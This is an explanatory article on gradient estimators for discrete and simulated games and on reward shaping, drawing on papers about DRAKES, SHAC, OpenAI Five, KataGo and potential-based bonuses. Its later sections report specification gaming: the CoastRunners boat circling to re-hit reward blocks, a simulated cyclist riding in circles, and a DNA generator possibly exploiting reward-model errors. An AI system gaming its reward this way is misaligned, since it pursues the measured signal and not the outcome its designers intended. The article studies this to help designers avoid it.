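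| Temperature | Weight of left | Weight of centre | Weight of right | Puck stops at | Slope of centre's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.656 | 0.141 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.876 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000008 | 0.999992 | 0.0000002 | 0.50 | 0.00008 |

At a low temperature τ, the mixture is almost a real push, but its slope is close to zero unless two totals nearly tie. Near a tie, the slope can reach 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and 25 at 0.01. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the game more realistic but the gradient noisier.

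Suppose the reward is −x², as in the first section, and the temperature is 1. The soft puck stops at 0.20, where the reward rises to the left. The chain rule gives a gradient of +0.18 for the left push's rating, −0.08 for the centre's and −0.10 for the right's. Following the gradient from this draw would raise the rating of a push that misses and lower the rating of the only one that scores. This happens because the slope describes the effect of moving the puck slightly to the left, whereas the left push would send it all the way to −2.

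The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice to play the game and the soft weights to compute the gradient. In the example, the puck stops at 0.5, where the slope of −x² is −1. Multiplying this by the slopes of the soft weights gives +0.45, −0.19 and −0.25, so the estimator makes the same mistake more strongly. Other draws usually correct it, because when the puck stops at −2 or 2, the slope is steeper and points back towards the centre. But averaging over draws doesn't always remove the error. The reward 3z² − 2z³ in the section on lost gradients is flat at both legal values, so the straight-through estimate is always 0, although the true slope is 1.

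### Half a piece on a square

The soft version of a game contains states that the real rules never produce. Suppose the policy never picks the centre push and picks each of the two misses half the time. At a temperature of 1, the weight of the right push is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the soft puck is equally likely to stop anywhere between −2 and 2. It stops in the goal half the time, although this policy never scores in the real game. Lowering the temperature reduces these false goals but doesn't remove them. They make up 27% of shots at a temperature of 0.5 and 5.5% at 0.1.

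A phantom goal can also change which policy scores best. With the reward −x² and a temperature of 5, splitting evenly between the two misses gives an average reward of about −0.12, because the soft puck stays near 0. Always choosing the centre push gives −0.25. An optimiser would therefore select the even split, even though its actual reward is −4.

Soft moves are harder to interpret in chess than in the shooting game, where we at least know what a puck at 0.20 means. A soft chess move might leave 0.6 of a knight on one square and 0.4 on another. If the first square lies between an enemy rook and the king, the rules don't determine whether the king is in check. A designer could use the soft logic of the last section and call it 0.4 of a check, but then has to decide which replies are legal, and the next soft move starts from this position. After a few moves, most pieces are spread over several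 squares. The straight-through estimator keeps the board legal during play, but it still needs a version of the rules that accepts fractions of pieces to compute a derivative.

A neural network used in place of a game's rules accepts fractional moves, because it accepts any numbers as input. In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) trained networks to predict the results of actions and then chose actions by gradient descent. Their simplest example had two actions, coded as −1 and 1. A network trained on only these two values predicted both rewards well, but its predictions had false peaks and valleys in between, where it had seen no data, and an optimiser starting there could get stuck. The researchers added random noise to the actions during training, which smoothed the predicted reward so that it rose steadily from the worse action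 to the better one.

In "soft thinking", a language model passes on a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network, instead of committing to one token at each step of its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues add Gumbel noise because it keeps the averages close to real tokens. They treat the noisy totals as the action and apply GRPO, a score-function method that doesn't differentiate the reward, so the checker can still return pass or fail. Across models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points over GRPO with ordinary tokens, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 2.19 points.

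### Two ways to train a DNA generator

The most direct comparison between soft moves and the score-function estimator comes from discrete diffusion models, which generate a sequence by starting with every position blank and filling in the blanks over many steps. The model makes discrete choices at each step, so the gradient is lost every time.

In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) introduced DRAKES, which replaces these choices with Gumbel-softmax mixtures so that the reward can be differentiated through the whole process. The partly filled sequences then contain mixtures of letters, which Wang and colleagues consider acceptable because the network takes lists of real numbers as input. In practice they backpropagate through only the later steps, which they found often works better than going back to the start.

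One task was to generate 200-letter DNA sequences that strongly activate genes in HepG2 cells, a human liver cell line. The reward was a neural network's prediction of this activity. DRAKES subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original generator. A second network, trained on different data, scored the results, and a third predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in those cells, as active sequences should be.

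In 2025, *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* compared these published results with results from diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only the reward's value, and from its own method, SDPO. SDPO trains on sequences from the original generator and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. The last column shows how closely the frequencies of three-letter combinations match those in the most active natural sequences. Wang and colleagues reported results for the version of DRAKES without a penalty.

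| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Similarity to active natural DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES, no penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| diffu-GRPO | 5.86 | 33.0% | 0.78 |
| SDPO | 6.30 | 94.8% | 0.90 |

The policy-gradient method, diffu-GRPO, reached a slightly higher predicted activity than DRAKES, but only a third of its sequences passed the accessibility check. It may have exploited errors in the reward network. If so, it did this without producing unusual DNA, since its sequences were more likely under the original generator than those from DRAKES, though less varied. Each training step took 1.51 seconds with diffu-GRPO and 6.02 seconds with DRAKES, which has to differentiate through the generation steps and the reward network.

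These figures don't show that policy gradients are worse for this task. Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDRF*, measured DRAKES again and got almost the same accessibility, 92.3%. Their own method, a policy gradient with a different penalty for leaving the original generator, reached 95.3% and filled in each sequence in 8 steps instead of 128. When they computed the penalty on states that the generator doesn't visit, accessibility fell to 52.5%. The choice of penalty therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the gradient reaches the policy, although all these comparisons come from developers of a competing method.

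More basically, DRAKES is limited by its need for a differentiable reward. When the true outcome is a win or a passed test, direct backpropagation therefore requires a smooth substitute for that outcome as well as soft moves. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) object to the need for a differentiable reward and add that differentiating through a large reward network can take a lot of memory. Their policy-gradient method, SEPO, can use any reward that a program can compute.

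### Backpropagation through time

In games of physical movement, actions are usually continuous, so the difficulty is in differentiating the rules that determine the next state. A differentiable simulator computes each next state and its derivatives with respect to the previous state and the action. Backpropagation through time uses these derivatives to compute the gradient over a whole game.

As the first section described, the simulator runs the game forwards, then works backwards from the slope of the reward at the final state. At each step, it multiplies the slope by the sensitivity B_t to find how the parameters affected the reward through that move, and adds the result to the gradient. It then multiplies the slope by the sensitivity A_t to carry it back to the previous state. If the game also gives rewards before the end, the simulator adds their slopes at the steps where they occur.

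Repeated multiplication by A_t can make gradients very large or very small in long games. Suppose the task is to balance a pole, and a small tilt grows by 10% per step. Over 200 steps, a change in the first tilt grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁸. If changes shrank by 10% per step instead, the factor would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the first moves would get almost no gradient. A_t includes the policy's reactions, so a policy that corrects the tilt can bring the factor below 1. An untrained policy doesn't make these corrections, so gradients are often worst at the start of training.

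A slope of 1.9 × 10⁸ may be a correct derivative and still be useless. If the reward can only vary between 0 and 1, it can rise at that rate for at most about five billionths of a unit, which is far less than any practical step. Limiting the step size, as most training software does, prevents a very large jump but doesn't make the direction informative.

In chaotic systems, small changes grow into large ones. When a puck bounces between round bumpers, for example, a slightly different angle at one bumper becomes a very different angle a few bumpers later. The average reward over many noisy games can still change gently with the parameters, but the slopes of single games are huge and differ in sign, so their average converges very slowly. Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, and found that the variance of the pathwise estimate overtook that of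 the score-function estimate as the simulation got longer.

They also give a bound that explains why. If rewards are bounded, the variance of the score-function estimate is at most proportional to the number of steps times the number of action dimensions, whatever the derivatives of the physics. In the pole example, the pathwise estimate's variance can grow by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, at every step, while the bound for the score-function estimate grows linearly with the number of steps.

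### Contacts and estimates that look precise

Contacts can produce large derivatives in a single step. Many simulators treat a wall as a stiff spring that pushes harder the deeper an object sinks into it. Suppose a puck has a mass of 1 kilogram and each time step lasts 0.01 seconds. With a spring constant of 10 newtons per metre, a puck that sinks one millimetre deeper ends the step moving away from the wall 0.1 millimetres per second faster. With a constant of 1,000, the difference is 10 millimetres per second. Stiffer springs are more realistic, because real walls hardly give way, but they make the derivatives larger.

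Contacts can also create real discontinuities. A ball thrown at a rectangular wall either just clears the top edge or hits the side and drops, so a tiny change in the angle of the throw can abruptly change the distance the ball travels. The pathwise estimator is then biased, for the same reason that it fails on a step at the goalpost. A simulator can round off the top of the wall so that the distance changes continuously. This makes the estimator correct on average, but Suh and colleagues show that its estimates may look no different in practice from those with the original wall.

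They call this empirical bias, and their simplest example is a random number that equals 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 for any β. With β = 0.001, it is almost always 0 and occasionally 1,000. If we take 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that all of them are 0, which makes the estimated average 0. If exactly one sample is 1,000, the estimate is 10. The true variance is 999, but the usual check computes variance from the same samples, so when they are all 0 the measured variance is also 0 and the estimate looks perfectly precise.

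An estimate has empirical bias if nearly all its samples cluster tightly around a value far from the true average. A softened rule can cause this. Suppose a puck scores if it stops to the right of 0, and the designer replaces the jump in score with a ramp 0.001 wide. The slope is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. A player who aims at 0 with the usual wobble lands on the ramp about four times in 10,000 shots. The true slope of the average score is 0.40, but 96% of batches of 100 shots give an estimate of exactly 0. The low-temperature Gumbel-softmax has a similar problem, because nearly all of its gradient comes from rare near-ties.

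Ordinary noise in a gradient estimate slows training, but empirical bias can lead it to a different result, because the estimates from every batch point in the same wrong direction. In one of Suh and colleagues' tests, a block had to move another by friction. Training with the pathwise estimator improved the results fastest at first, but then pushed the block over the edge where it slides off, and the results quickly got worse.

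### Mixing the two estimators

The pathwise estimator is precise where the game is smooth, and the score-function estimator remains correct where it jumps. A trainer can compute both and average them,

mixed gradient = α × pathwise estimate + (1 − α) × score-function estimate,

where α is between 0 and 1. The usual choice of α, called inverse-variance weighting, gives the less noisy estimate more weight:

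α = (variance of score-function estimate) / (sum of both variances).

A shooter aims at 2 with the usual wobble, and the reward is −x². The pathwise estimate from one shot has a variance of 4. The score-function estimate has a variance of 47 if its baseline is the reward of a shot without wobble. The formula gives α = 0.92, and the mixture has a variance of 3.7, slightly lower than the pathwise estimate's 4.

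With the real score the same formula fails badly. At an aim of 1, every pathwise estimate is 0, so its measured variance is 0 and α is 1. The mixture relies completely on the estimate that is wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore limit α by how much the two estimates disagree. Let D be the distance between them, let e be a margin of error for the score-function estimate, and let γ be the largest error the trainer will accept. They choose α so that

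e + αD ≤ γ.

The mixture differs from the score-function estimate by αD, and that estimate differs from the true gradient by at most e, so the total error is at most αD + e as long as the margin e holds. Inverse-variance weighting sets α if it keeps this sum within the limit γ. Otherwise, α is lowered to (γ − e)/D, or to zero if e alone exceeds γ, which leaves only the score-function estimate.

For example, suppose the player takes 400 shots at an aim of 1. The score-function estimate is about −0.345, with a margin of roughly 0.05, and the pathwise estimate is 0. If γ is 0.1, then α is 0.05/0.345, or about 0.14. The mixture is then −0.295, which has the right sign and is within 0.05 of the true slope.

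Suh and colleagues tested the mixture on several simulated tasks. In one, a block had to push another to a target over 200 steps. The pathwise estimator did better with a soft spring (a constant of 10) and the score-function estimator did better with a stiff one (1,000), while the mixture followed whichever was better. In a tennis task, a controller with 21 parameters had to bounce balls towards a target. The pathwise estimator missed many of the balls, while the mixture and the score-function estimator both solved the task, the mixture slightly faster. These gains are modest, and each pathwise sample takes more computation than a score-function sample.

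### The 2026 re-examination

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments with the original code. They confirmed that pathwise gradients fail near jumps and that inverse-variance weighting then gives them too much weight, but they criticised the remedy. The margin e comes from the score-function estimate, which is very noisy, so with few samples the method sets α to 0 and discards the pathwise estimate when a less noisy estimate would help most. The acceptable error γ also needs tuning for each task, and the values they used ranged from 0.005 to 100 million.

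They propose a test that doesn't use the score-function estimate. It compares how much the rewards vary with how much their slopes vary. On a smooth curve the two are linked, because a reward that varies a lot must either have a steep average slope or a slope that changes. For a quadratic reward with noise of standard deviation σ, the relation is exact:

variance of slopes = 2 × (variance of rewards)/σ² − 2 × (average slope)².

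With the reward −x² and an aim of 2, the rewards have a variance of 18 and the slopes average −4, so the right-hand side is 36 − 32 = 4, which equals the variance of the slopes. Real rewards aren't exactly quadratic, so the test multiplies the first term on the right by 1 − c, with c = 0.3, and adds an allowance for sampling error on the left. If the variance of the slopes is still too small, the method treats this as a sign of a jump and uses only the score-function estimate. Otherwise it uses inverse-variance weighting.

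At an aim of 1, the test can detect the jump in score at the goalposts. The real score has a variance of 0.25, so the right-hand side is 2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35. The slopes are all 0, so unless the allowance is larger than 0.35, the test fails and the player uses the score-function estimate. At an aim of 5, 100 shots will almost certainly all miss. The rewards and the slopes then both have zero variance, so the test passes. It can detect a jump only if some samples land on each side of it.

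On the 2022 tasks, the new method matched or outperformed the old mixture, with the same c throughout. It kept working with as few as 10 samples on the task with the wall, where the old method fell back on the score-function estimate. Onoda and colleagues had expected biased gradients on the stiff-spring task, but both methods set α close to inverse-variance weighting because the stiffness had made the gradients noisy rather than biased.

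This led them to ask whether bias matters much in ordinary robot simulations. For these they used plain inverse-variance weighting, with a separate α for each time step and action dimension. The method compares the two estimates across many parallel simulations and mixes the gradients with respect to the actions before carrying the result back through the policy network. Separate weights make sense because the pathwise gradient passes through more physics steps for early actions than for late ones, and a single α would have to be a compromise between them. The parallel simulations already provide the samples, so the method needs no extra runs.

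They tested it with a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". To make bias more likely, they made the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for the ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper. The comparison included GIPPO, a 2023 method that reduces the influence of unreliable pathwise gradients within the standard algorithm PPO.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Ant, stiff contacts | Hopper, stiff contacts |
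|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function only | Worst | Poor | Better than pathwise only |
| Pathwise only | Similar to the other mixtures | Poor | Worse than score-function only |
| GIPPO | Similar | Good | Failed |
| 2022 mixture | Similar | Good | Good |
| Inverse variance, one weight | Similar | Good | Good |
| Inverse variance, weight per step | Similar | Best | Best |

The 2022 mixture, which guards against bias, did no better than simple inverse-variance weighting, even after tuning. Per-step weights, which only control variance, improved the results. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the main obstacle in these tasks. They didn't run their new discontinuity test on the robots, so the evidence that bias was unimportant is indirect. It also covers only three tasks in one type of simulator.

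Much of the 2022 conclusion still holds. Suh and colleagues had already named stiffness and chaos as sources of variance, and their examples of bias at real jumps remain valid. The suggestion that bias explains why pathwise gradients struggle on robots in general has weakened, and so has the case for a special safeguard by default. The robot tests used spring contacts, which are stiff but continuous, and running robots usually earn most of their reward from speed, which is also continuous. Putting a win-or-loss score at the end of the same simulation reintroduces the jump. Per-step weighting does not protect against it, because the pathwise gradients would be zero with zero variance and would get all the weight.

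### Cutting the trajectory short

Instead of reweighting a gradient that has passed through 200 steps of physics, a trainer can stop it from travelling so far. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), published in 2022, differentiates through a short window of the game and then asks a critic, a network trained to predict the eventual outcome from a state, how well the rest is likely to go. For a window of h steps it maximises

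r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h V(s_h),

where r₀ to r_(h−1) are the rewards in the window, γ is now the discount factor, and V(s_h) is the critic's prediction from the state at the end. The next window starts where this one stopped, so the policy still practises on the whole game.

In the pole example, a window of 32 steps limits the growth to a factor of 1.1³², or about 21, instead of 1.9 × 10⁸. DRAKES also limits how far the gradient travels, but by ignoring the early steps of each sequence, whereas SHAC gives every step a gradient and replaces the later part of the game with a prediction.

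The critic can also smooth the outcome. Suppose a window ends with the puck at 2, and random bumps during the rest of the game will shift it by a standard normal amount. An ideal critic would predict a 0.157 chance of a goal, with a slope of −0.238, as in the table for the first shooting game. The real score has no slope at that point, but the prediction does because it averages over all the possible bumps.

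The critic introduces a new source of bias, because the policy follows the critic's slope and not just its value. A critic whose value is never off by more than 0.01 can still have a badly wrong slope. If its error is 0.01 × sin(100x), the slope is off by up to 1, four times the true slope in the example. A shorter window relies more on the critic, and a longer one more on the simulator's derivatives. If the game gives no reward until the end, most windows contain no reward, and the whole gradient comes from the critic.

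Later methods adjust this compromise. AHAC, which Bozkurt and colleagues tested alongside SHAC, adapts the length of the window. AGPO, which Onoda and colleagues describe, weights the simulator's gradients according to how much they vary within a batch.

Short windows still work best when the reward has a slope. A critic can in principle supply a slope when the reward has none, but this wasn't enough in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, where SHAC and AHAC did much worse with the hard reward than with the soft one.

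## Writing intermediate rewards by hand

Many designers supplement a win-or-loss reward with intermediate rewards for progress, a practice researchers call shaping. They base these rewards on quantities that the state already records, such as the distance to a goal, a fighter's health, the material on a chessboard or the territory on a Go board. This is easy, but the added rewards can change which policy is best.

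### Dense rewards and differentiable rewards

A reward is dense if it differs between most of the states the policy visits, and sparse if it is the same in nearly all of them. People often confuse density with differentiability because distance, the most familiar dense reward, is also differentiable.

The table compares four rewards for a shooter who aims at 5, where only about one shot in 31,600 scores. The last column shows how many shots the score-function estimator needs before its typical error falls to the size of the slope. For the two distance rewards, the baseline is −5, the reward for a shot without wobble.

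| Reward | Differs between most shots | Slope for a puck at 5 | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance from the centre | Yes | −1 | About 2 |
| The same distance, rounded to a whole number | Yes | 0 | About 2 |
| Relaxed goal at a temperature of 0.1 | Hardly | Practically 0 | Over 10,000 |
| Real score | No | 0 | About 31,700 |

The rounded distance is useless to a pathwise estimator because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The score-function estimator does about as well with the rounded distance as with the exact one, since it only requires that pucks stopping further left get higher rewards. The relaxed goal is differentiable everywhere except at the centre, but nearly all shots from this aim get almost the same reward.

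Most hand-written rewards in games change in steps, like the rounded distance. Material in chess changes in whole pawns, and gold in a strategy game changes in whole coins. These rewards can guide a sampling method, but they aren't differentiable even when they are dense.

In longer games, intermediate rewards also help show which action deserves credit. In the earlier example of 100 shots, seeing each result instead of only the share that scored made the slope estimate much more precise. Those separate results added up to the true outcome, so they didn't change the objective. Most intermediate rewards don't, so the designer also has to decide how much each is worth compared with a win.

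Suppose a chess program gets 1 point for a win and 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material it captures. By the usual values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, the opponent starts with 39 pawns' worth of material. Capturing all of it earns 3.9 points, nearly four times as much as winning. A policy trained on this reward may pass up a quick checkmate to keep capturing pieces.

### The reward for OpenAI Five

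In 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions. In the game, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. The table shows part of the reward.

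| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero that gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that makes the kill |
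| Spending a minute in the wrong lane | −9 | The hero in that lane |

The weights are hard to interpret one at a time. The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Similarly, the agent receives two-thirds of the reward for a building gradually as the building loses health, and the rest when it falls.

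The reward for health is a smooth curve. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health value of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2,

and each change in this value earns twice that amount. The curve is five times as steep near death as near full health, so a weak hero gains more from healing than a strong one. Although the curve is differentiable, OpenAI trained with PPO, which uses only the reward's value, and ran the game as a black box.

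The trainer adjusts these rewards in three ways. First, it subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so two equally matched copies of the policy gain nothing on average by prolonging a game to collect more gold.

The second adjustment multiplies every reward by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, except the reward for winning. Heroes grow stronger and collect more rewards as a game goes on, so without this adjustment the policy would learn mainly from the late stages. A thousand gold earns 6 points at the start but 1.3 after half an hour.

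The third adjustment shares rewards within the team. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is m, the hero receives

(1 − w)ρ + w × m,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points, the others earn nothing and w is 0.3. The first hero receives 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. The real aim corresponds to w = 1, because the heroes win or lose together, but then each hero's reward also depends heavily on what the other four did. In tests on early training, w = 0 worked best at first, and 0.5 worked best once the policy had improved. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later in training, but they didn't test this.

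The designers added the penalty for being in the wrong lane because, during training, all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases. This brought higher rewards in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The designers assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalised it for leaving them. A later test showed that the assignments had helped little.

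In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained a policy on wins and losses alone. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. The policy reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. Training on wins and losses took much more data than training on the full reward, and the policy seemed weaker early in the game than near the end.

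This experiment also changed the discount factor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The usual setting had a horizon of about 180 seconds, which reduces a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. The win-or-loss run had a horizon of an hour, so the same win kept about 44% of its value. The policy still learned to play competently without intermediate rewards, which surprised the researchers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have reached a professional level.

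### Margin and the chance of winning

In Go, the obvious intermediate quantity is the margin of victory. It distinguishes a narrow loss from a heavy one, but maximising it isn't the same as maximising the chance of winning.

Suppose Black has to choose between two moves:

| Move | If Black wins | If Black loses | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | By 1.5 points | By 10.5 points | 90% | +0.3 |
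| Bold | By 31.5 points | By 20.5 points | 60% | +10.7 |

A player who maximises the average margin chooses the bold move and loses four times as often. The average margin can even be positive for a player who will probably lose. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes a player who will probably lose narrowly but has a small chance of capturing a large group of stones. With a 70% chance of losing by 2.5 points and a 30% chance of winning by 21.5, the average margin is +4.7.

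But the chance of winning can be a poor guide once one side is far ahead. If two moves both win for certain, a player who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer the one that wins by more. KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself, combines the two objectives. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the value of a game that ends with a margin of x as

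sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and b is the width of the board. Before each search for a move, the program sets x₀ to the margin its network currently predicts. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent is steepest at x₀ and flattens out far from it, so each extra point counts most near the margin the program already expects, and the program has little reason to chase very large but unlikely gains.

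With c = 0.4, x₀ = 0 and a board 19 points wide, the safe move has an average value of 0.81 and the bold one 0.27. A player maximising KataGo's formula would therefore choose the safe move, as would a player who cares only about winning.

However, the formula doesn't always rank moves as that player would. Suppose one move wins by 1.5 points 95% of the time, another wins by 21.5 points 93% of the time, and both lose by 10.5 otherwise. The formula gives them 0.91 and 1.05, so the second move scores higher even though its chance of winning is two percentage points lower. Wu changed the objective intentionally, adding the margin to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage.

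### A bonus that cancels out

Designers can leave the objective unchanged by using a bonus that cancels out over the game. Suppose a puck starts ten steps from the goal, and the player moves it one step forward or back each turn. Reaching the goal scores 1 and ends the game. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward t turns later is worth 0.99ᵗ as much.

The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. A player who goes straight to the goal earns 0.96 in bonuses and 0.91 for the goal, or 1.87 in total. A player who steps forward and back for ever earns a bonus every second turn:

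0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0.

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

The loop pays because stepping back costs nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a bonus that charges for it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, let Φ be 0.1 for each step the puck has advanced. The first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and the step back earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The step back comes one turn later, so its discounted value is −0.099, and the loop earns exactly 0.

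The same cancellation happens on any route through the game. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for a game of N steps:

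shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The player's actions can't change Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the game starts. If the potential of the final state is zero, every route from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the same.

| Reward | Going straight to the goal | Stepping forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.91 | 0 |
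| Goal plus 0.1 per step forward | 1.87 | 5.0 |
| Goal plus potential-based bonus | 0.91 | 0 |

The goal's potential is 0 here, so the last step forward gets a bonus of −0.9, which cancels the bonuses from the earlier steps. The player gets the same total as before, but some of it comes earlier.

Klassen (2016) shows in lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The amount is the same for every action in that state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. This holds for any policy, not just the best one, so a policy within 0.01 of the best shaped return is also within 0.01 of the best original return.

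### When the guarantee holds

The bonus must use the same discount factor as the training objective, and the potential must depend only on the state. If the game can go on forever, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero.

The potential must also be zero wherever a game ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with zero potential gives shaped rewards of 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.99, these are 990 and 109.9, so the policy learns to enter the first state even though its original reward is 0. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

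The same rule applies when the trainer stops a game after a fixed number of steps. The state where the game stops is then a final state, so its potential must be zero in that game, but it can keep its usual potential in games that continue past it. Software that computes Φ from the state alone will wrongly use the usual potential at the cutoff unless the trainer adds a special case.

Grześ reports that two research groups showed that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of games with several players. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Here too, the potential must be zero when the game ends, or shaping can create a new equilibrium.

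Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some games. A designer who knows the game can still use some of these changes safely. In the ten-step game, a forward bonus of up to about 0.02 is safe, because stepping back and forth then earns less than finishing. With γ = 0.999 the limit falls to about 0.002, because later bonuses keep more of their value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

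### Boats and bicycles that go in circles

Learning systems have found such loops in practice. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

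The best-known case is the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the designers wanted the agent to finish the race as fast as possible, but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. This reward was flawed because the best way to maximise it was to circle and hit the same blocks over and over, which is what the agent learned to do. OpenAI published the experiment in 2016 and reported that the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

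Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping can change the best policy if it isn't potential-based, as with the reward for hitting blocks here. When the boat returns to the same place and the blocks have reappeared, the game is back in the same state, so a potential-based bonus would cancel out over the lap, apart from the effect of discounting. The fraction of the course completed would be a safer potential. The boat would gain reward by advancing, lose as much by going back, and earn nothing for hitting blocks.

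Rewarding the potential itself, instead of changes in it, causes a similar problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two forms and calls the first one direct reward shaping. In the ten-step game, direct shaping would give 0.1 per turn for each step the puck has advanced. A player who moves back and forth between the eighth and ninth steps would average about 0.85 per turn. Continuing for ever would be worth about 85, while entering the goal would end the game for 1 point plus at most one more shaping reward.

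OpenAI Five's reward isn't potential-based either. Berner and colleagues say they modelled it loosely on the idea but that the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero gets a reward for gaining gold and keeps it after losing the gold, so a hero that gains 100 gold, loses it and regains it is rewarded twice. The policy still learned to win, so a reward can work well without the guarantee. But the designers had no proof in advance that theirs would, and had to check by playing matches.

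The temporal-logic rewards in the section on smooth rules avoid some of this risk because they start from a formal condition. However, Bozkurt and colleagues warn that adding heuristic bonuses to these rewards can change the objective again.

### The limits of potential-based shaping

The cancellation that makes a potential-based bonus safe also limits how much it can help. In the original shooting game, each shot ends the game, so the potential of the stopping point must be zero. The bonus is then −Φ(s₀) for every shot, whether the puck stops at 0.5 or 50, so a player who aims at 5 learns nothing from it. The distance reward in the first table helps this player, but it isn't potential-based, so the designer has to check separately that it leads to the right aim.

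Longer games have a similar problem if the trainer uses the return from a whole game. The total bonus is constant for a given start, so a pathwise estimator that differentiates it gets a gradient of zero, even if the potential is smooth. In this case, potential-based shaping can't provide the gradient that a win-or-loss reward lacks.

With the score-function estimator, the trainer can weight each action by the discounted return that follows it. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from the return after step t. Since Φ(s_t) doesn't depend on the action taken at step t, it acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. If every sampled game ends in a loss, the shaping bonuses still make individual gradient estimates nonzero, but on average they add no information about which actions lead to a win.

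Shaping can help more when the learner considers only the next few rewards. At the start of the ten-step game, a learner that considers only the next reward gets +0.099 for moving forward, compared with 0 without shaping. A method that learns from a few steps and then uses a critic can also benefit before the critic has learned much.

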